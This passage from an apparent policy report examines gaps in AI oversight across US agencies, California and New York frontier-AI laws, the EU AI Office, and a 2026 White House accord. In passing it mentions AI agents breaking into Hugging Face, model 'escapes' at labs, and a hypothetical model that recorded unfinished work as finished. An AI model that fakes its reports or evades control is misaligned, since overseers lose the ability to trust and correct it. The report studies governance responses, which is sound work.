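A sceptic could object that the table makes the law look weaker than it is. Hacking, extortion and making biological weapons are crimes whatever tools people use. If a developer carelessly lets an agent damage someone's computers, the victim can sue for negligence. Neither the police nor the courts need an AI mandate to handle these cases, and the threat of prison or a large judgment may influence a company more than a reporting requirement would.

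This answer works well when a person uses a model to do harm, but less well when nobody intended the harm. The main American and British hacking offences require intent to gain access without permission, which an engineer who misconfigures a test doesn't have. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but it requires damage and a victim who knows whom to sue. The Philadelphia police suffered no significant damage and didn't know for 81 days that a model was involved. The human rights committee adds that large developers have too much freedom to pass their liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems.

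Some gaps are deliberate. California's legislators cut back a broader bill. According to the bill analysis, they limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, and reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They could reasonably have worried that reports of near misses would overwhelm a small office, or that publishing details of a company's weaknesses would help thieves. In Washington, the White House's AI Action Plan encourages open-weight models, so the lack of a federal power to stop their release looks more like a policy choice than an omission. The peer in the Lords debate attributed the British government's hesitation to fear of impeding growth.

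Waiting to regulate is easier to defend when people disagree about the danger, because a government that waits may avoid writing the wrong rule. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

When a legislature deliberately leaves a gap between mandates, no agency has to act on the risk, but there may be nothing to fix. The legislature's reasons can become outdated, though. California's governor signed the narrower law in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

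## Can old mandates be stretched, or are new ones needed?

A government can try to close a gap between its agencies' mandates in four ways. Its agencies can read their existing powers more broadly, or they can pool what they know. Its legislature can give one of them a new mandate over frontier models, or write a law for developers and set up a body to enforce it. The first two are quicker because they don't require a new statute, but without one an agency can't gain a power it lacks.

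### Reading old powers more broadly

The argument for starting with existing agencies is mostly about speed and expertise. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues argue in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (2024) that a new American AI agency would take years to fund and staff, while companies across the economy are already using AI. They also think it is easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about aviation and every other industry.

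Corrigan and colleagues use the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and onboard equipment. This authority applies whether or not an aircraft has AI on board, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article about the research. The FAA would still have to update its rules on testing software, training staff and licensing pilots. Corrigan and colleagues also expect shortages of AI specialists and agreed tests to hold back agencies across the government.

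Agencies may also have powers over AI that they have never looked for. In 2019 President Trump ordered regulators to review their authority over AI, and the health department was one of the few to respond. It found that laws on civil rights, education and safe industry practices could apply to AI even though they did not mention it.

Stretching existing mandates works best at the application layer. The FAA already regulates companies that make cockpit equipment, but it has no such relationship with the developer of a general-purpose model. Corrigan and colleagues accept that some chatbots may not fit under any agency, and they don't rule out new powers to cover them.

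The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum by Bullock and colleagues, examines whether the American government could track and license advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models without new legislation. It concludes that the government could not do all of this, but that several existing laws could cover part of it. The table lists the five sources of authority that the memorandum rates as most promising.

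| Authority | What the government could do with it | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report on training, security and test results | Past governments mostly used this power for one-off surveys of an industry; using the act to ration chips or halt training would be unprecedented |
| Export Administration Regulations | Require a licence before a company sends a closed model abroad | Published software is generally exempt, and limits on publication could violate free speech |
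| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Make sales to foreign customers depend on safety tests | It needs a declared emergency and a foreign party, and its exemption for "informational materials" may cover model weights |
| Conditions on federal contracts and grants | Require audits from companies that take public money | A company can turn the money down |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Treat careless development as an unfair practice | The law is about harm to consumers, and the agency has little experience with weapons or national security |

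President Biden stretched an old law, the Defense Production Act, to cover AI. The act dates from the Korean War and originally served to keep industry supplying the military. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that used it to make developers of the most powerful models tell the Commerce Department about their training, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement without a vote in Congress. The act itself also expires unless Congress renews it.

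The FTC's record on data security is a more encouraging precedent. The agency had no general statute on how companies should protect customers' data, so it argued that careless security was an unfair practice. Most of the companies it accused settled, agreeing to improve their security and let outsiders audit it. A federal appeals court upheld the agency's authority in 2015, but in 2018 another threw out one of its orders for being too vague. The FTC could try the same approach with careless AI development, if its leaders wanted to. But it would have to show an injury to consumers, which could be hard if the people killed in an attack planned with a model's help had never used the model.

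Weapons law covers that harm more directly but is harder to apply to a developer. Under a 1989 act, the government can ask a court to stop anyone from knowingly helping to develop a biological weapon. In theory, it could use this power to block the release of a dangerous model. The Institute for Law & AI found no precedent for such a case. A developer that knows only that some stranger might misuse its model could well persuade a judge that it isn't knowingly helping anyone develop a weapon.

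### Cigarettes, power stations and herring boats

An agency that stretches its powers has to defend the result in court, and three Supreme Court decisions show how hard that can be.

In 1996 the FDA decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. This fitted the statute's wording fairly well, since the statute covers articles intended to affect how the body works. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's reading five to four. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them because nobody could make them safe. Yet Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965 and had kept it on sale. The FDA had also said for decades that it had no such power. An agency that suddenly decided an old definition covered chatbots would face similar questions, including whether the rest of its statute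 made sense for them and what it had previously said about its own power.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was about a plan to cut carbon dioxide from power stations. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency read "system" to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The court rejected this reading by six votes to three because Congress had not clearly authorized so large a step. Requiring a licence to train a frontier model would be a similar step, and none of the laws in the table clearly authorizes it.

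In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended 40 years of judges deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges may still give some weight to an agency's expertise, especially if the agency has held the same view for a long time. A new reading that an agency adopts because of AI won't have that advantage.

These decisions leave room for modest steps. The FTC has explicit power to demand documents, and courts have usually let presidents attach conditions to government contracts. The legal risk grows as an agency moves from asking a developer questions to telling it which models it may train.

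A failed attempt to stretch an old mandate can also prepare the way for a new statute. In 2009, nine years after the FDA lost, Congress gave it power over tobacco and told it to reissue much of its 1996 rule. No cigarette could pass the test for medical devices, so Congress replaced it with one that asks whether the FDA's tobacco rules are appropriate for protecting public health. This is a reasonable argument for trying old powers first, but AI could change a lot during a nine-year delay.

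### A hub for the agencies

In 2023 Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement for the United States instead of a department of AI. A central technical agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would advise the sector regulators, which would keep their powers. That year the British government planned a similar arrangement, with a central team to watch for AI risks across its regulators' remits.

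A hub would help most where agencies have enough power but not enough expertise. One team that knew how to test a language model could help the banking supervisor, the medical device agency and the aviation authority, none of which could easily hire such a team alone. A hub could also compare agencies' reports. In the hypothetical case of the model that recorded unfinished work as finished, it could have compared the banking supervisor's finding with the data protection authority's complaint and asked whether the bank and the hospital used the same model, though it would still have missed the phone company, which had nothing to report.

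The United Kingdom's competition, data protection and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year. The members plan work together, share research and try to avoid giving firms conflicting instructions. In April 2024 they began a one-year pilot in which a company could ask a question that concerned at least two of them and get a joint answer. The answers were informal and didn't bind the regulators.

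The forum can't investigate a company, issue a fine or overrule a member. Legal limits on sharing confidential information still apply to each regulator. The medical device regulator, which might be the first agency to hear about a dangerous chatbot, isn't a member. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving the forum a basis in statute, but the government declined.

Cooperation works quite well when the agencies' powers complement each other. In the Grok case, the data protection regulator opened its own investigation alongside Ofcom's. The law it enforces also covered images made in the separate app, which Ofcom could not pursue.

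Coordination works badly for risks that no member can act on. Of the ten gaps that the Commons business committee listed, at least half are missing powers, such as the power to halt a deployment, and coordination would not give the four regulators those powers. A hub is still worth having because it is cheap and its records would show a legislature which powers are missing, but the legislature would then have to pass a law to grant them.

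### A financial regulator and an emergency office

California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI and gave the work to agencies with other main jobs.

California's AI developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, wildfires and chemical spills. The choice makes sense if an AI incident resembles a chemical spill. The office already takes reports of hazardous spills at any hour through its warning centre, and it houses the state's cybersecurity centre. But it is not a regulator with inspectors who examine companies, and the state's attorney general has to take violators to court.

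New York nearly made a similar choice. The bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have required developers to make their full safety protocols available to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and its attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will now oversee the law and receive reports under it.

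Hochul's complaint about vague duties explains why the law moved closer to California's, but not why it gave authority to a financial regulator. The most likely reason is that the department already knew how to supervise companies. It has licensed cryptocurrency firms since 2015 and enforced detailed cybersecurity rules since 2017. It can also write rules for AI developers, which suits a law whose first draft Hochul found too vague. Alston & Bird, a law firm, says the law gives the department direct authority over large AI developers operating in New York, "not just those in financial services".

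The laws so far offer little support for the worry that a banking regulator will treat a frontier model as another supplier to banks, or that an emergency office will take an interest only after a disaster. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that both states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The two legislatures chose these risks themselves, without drawing on banking, and their choice of agency did not affect the list.

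New York's new mandate also repeats some gaps in the California law it copies. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes New York's list of reportable incidents, which includes a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". An escape that a developer stops before it causes such harm would usually not be reportable in either state.

It is harder to tell whether the agencies' habits affect how they do the work. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same period its financial regulator gives banks to report cyberattacks, but the 72 hours were in the bill before the regulator had any part in it. A more likely example of an inherited habit is the requirement that large developers file a statement about their ownership with the new office, since financial regulators typically want this information.

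*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date, so the office has not yet supervised anyone. Its rules will be better evidence. If they require a senior executive to certify compliance every year, as the department's cybersecurity rules do, AI developers may benefit from a useful practice in banking regulation. If they focus mainly on keeping a model's service online, the worry will have been justified. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the emergency office must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027.

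Both states also have to keep track of federal policy. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that New York's office may accept federal rules or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. That would spare developers from reporting the same event twice, but a weaker federal standard could replace the state's if the office approved it.

### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Act gives the European Union a body, the AI Office, that oversees AI developers directly. The office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The duties on developers of such models have applied since August 2025.

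For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

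If the model that faked its records posed systemic risk, the AI Office could therefore, unlike the invented banking supervisor, ask the developer for the tests it ran before release, repeat them, and require a fix that would apply to the bank, the hospital and the phone company at once.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees developers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general | AI Office |
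| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| What counts as a serious risk | Named catastrophes in a single incident | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
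| Strongest remedy | Fines | Fines | Removal from the market |

The main objection to the European approach is that most developers are outside Europe. An American company could keep its best model out of Europe, and the AI Office would have little control over how the company used it at home. But the European market is large enough that most developers will want to sell there, and a company that fixes a fault for European customers will usually fix it for everyone. This doesn't answer the objection for models that a company never intends to sell.

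Another objection is about who controls the regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that American AI companies need independent standards and audits, not a regulator controlled by the White House. The FTC's history gives this some weight, since new leaders reversed its approach to biased algorithms under the same statute. But auditors need supervision too. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Independent AI auditors would probably need oversight from a similar body with its own mandate.

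### Regulating the company, or registering the model

A law for developers can regulate whole companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, identified by a measure such as annual spending on AI research. Bank regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole instead of licensing each loan.

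Their approach suits internal deployment, where the danger may come from how a company guards its research, supervises its own AI agents or uses one model to build the next. A rule that applies only once a product is released doesn't cover these activities. The approach also works better as technology changes. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing power this uses.

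Regulating companies by how much they spend can miss dangerous developers. A small firm could retrain an open-weight model for hacking at little cost and stay far below any spending threshold. Defenders of the approach can answer that the largest companies usually reach dangerous abilities first, so supervising them gives time to prepare for the rest. That seems right for most new abilities, but supervising the largest companies gives no protection from the small firm once it has the model.

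A lighter option is a government register of large models, which Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. Developers would have to register their models and confidentially describe how they trained them and what the models can do. Businesses would be allowed to use only registered models. The government would at least know which models existed and whom to contact about them.

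Registration is valuable because other agencies could use it. If every report of a medication error or a failed bank control had to include the model's registration number, someone could sort the reports by model and find the common fault. A register could also help the hub more than another meeting would, because agencies would have a shared way to identify the model in each case. Registration doesn't make a model safe, however, since a developer could fill in the form truthfully for a dangerous one.

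### New mandates have limits too

A law written for frontier AI still has to specify what it covers, so it will sort risks as well.

Computing thresholds are the clearest example. A common estimate of the computing power used to train a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data.

Evo 2, a biology model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, works in a similar way but learns from DNA. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters. Training therefore took about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or 2.2 × 10²⁴, operations, which is less than a quarter of the European threshold and about a forty-fifth of the Californian one. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, but another team could add them back and stay below both thresholds.

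The low thresholds needed to catch such a model would also catch many harmless ones. A legislature could deal with this by writing a separate rule for models trained on biological data. Biden's 2023 order did so, with a threshold a thousand times lower than its general one.

Lists of catastrophes have different gaps. Suppose the fault in the invented hospital's tool killed one patient in each of 60 hospitals over a year. California and New York would probably not count this as a catastrophic risk, because the deaths didn't happen in a single incident and the model didn't help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade control. The European definition is broader, and a death can count as a serious incident. But the EU's voluntary code names four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.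 Signatories must also look for other risks, but a company with limited time will probably focus on these four.

The new laws are still less narrow than the old ones. A threshold based on training is at least about the model, whereas a medical claim or a data breach has little to do with what a model can do. By the test for distortion, what a frontier law leaves out matters only if nobody else covers it. Device regulators could handle the 60 deaths if the tool counted as a medical device. But harms could go uncovered if officials assume that the new body now handles everything about AI and the older agencies stop looking for them.

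### The White House accord and its task force

The American federal government has combined two of these remedies without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: internal controls on what models can do during training and deployment, an in-house team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

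In content, this is a regime for developers, and in some ways it is well designed. It applies to companies rather than products, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, and it starts during training. It would have been relevant to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which no sector agency had both the power and the duty to handle.

But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution and was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

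The companies later agreed to some dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

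An earlier scheme has the same weakness. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary process for giving national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but it gives the government no authority to block a release (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

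Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that met the companies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes its job as coordinating the federal effort and reporting to the president. Its members include the defence and Treasury secretaries, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). The deadline falls in February 2027.

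*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has already asked the president's science advisers to evaluate three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The first two are what one would expect from a group led by an intelligence chief. The third is broader and could include loss of control, which hardly any sector agency covers. Discrimination and emotional dependence on chatbots are not on the list, although one of the vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whose agency has asked companies about excessive chatbot use.

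Ferguson's role also suggests how the accord could acquire some legal force. The FTC has long treated a broken public promise, such as a false privacy policy, as a deceptive practice. If a company falsely told customers that independent auditors had checked its models, the agency could sue. It would have to argue that the company misled its customers, and the model's danger would matter to the case only as far as those customers cared about it.
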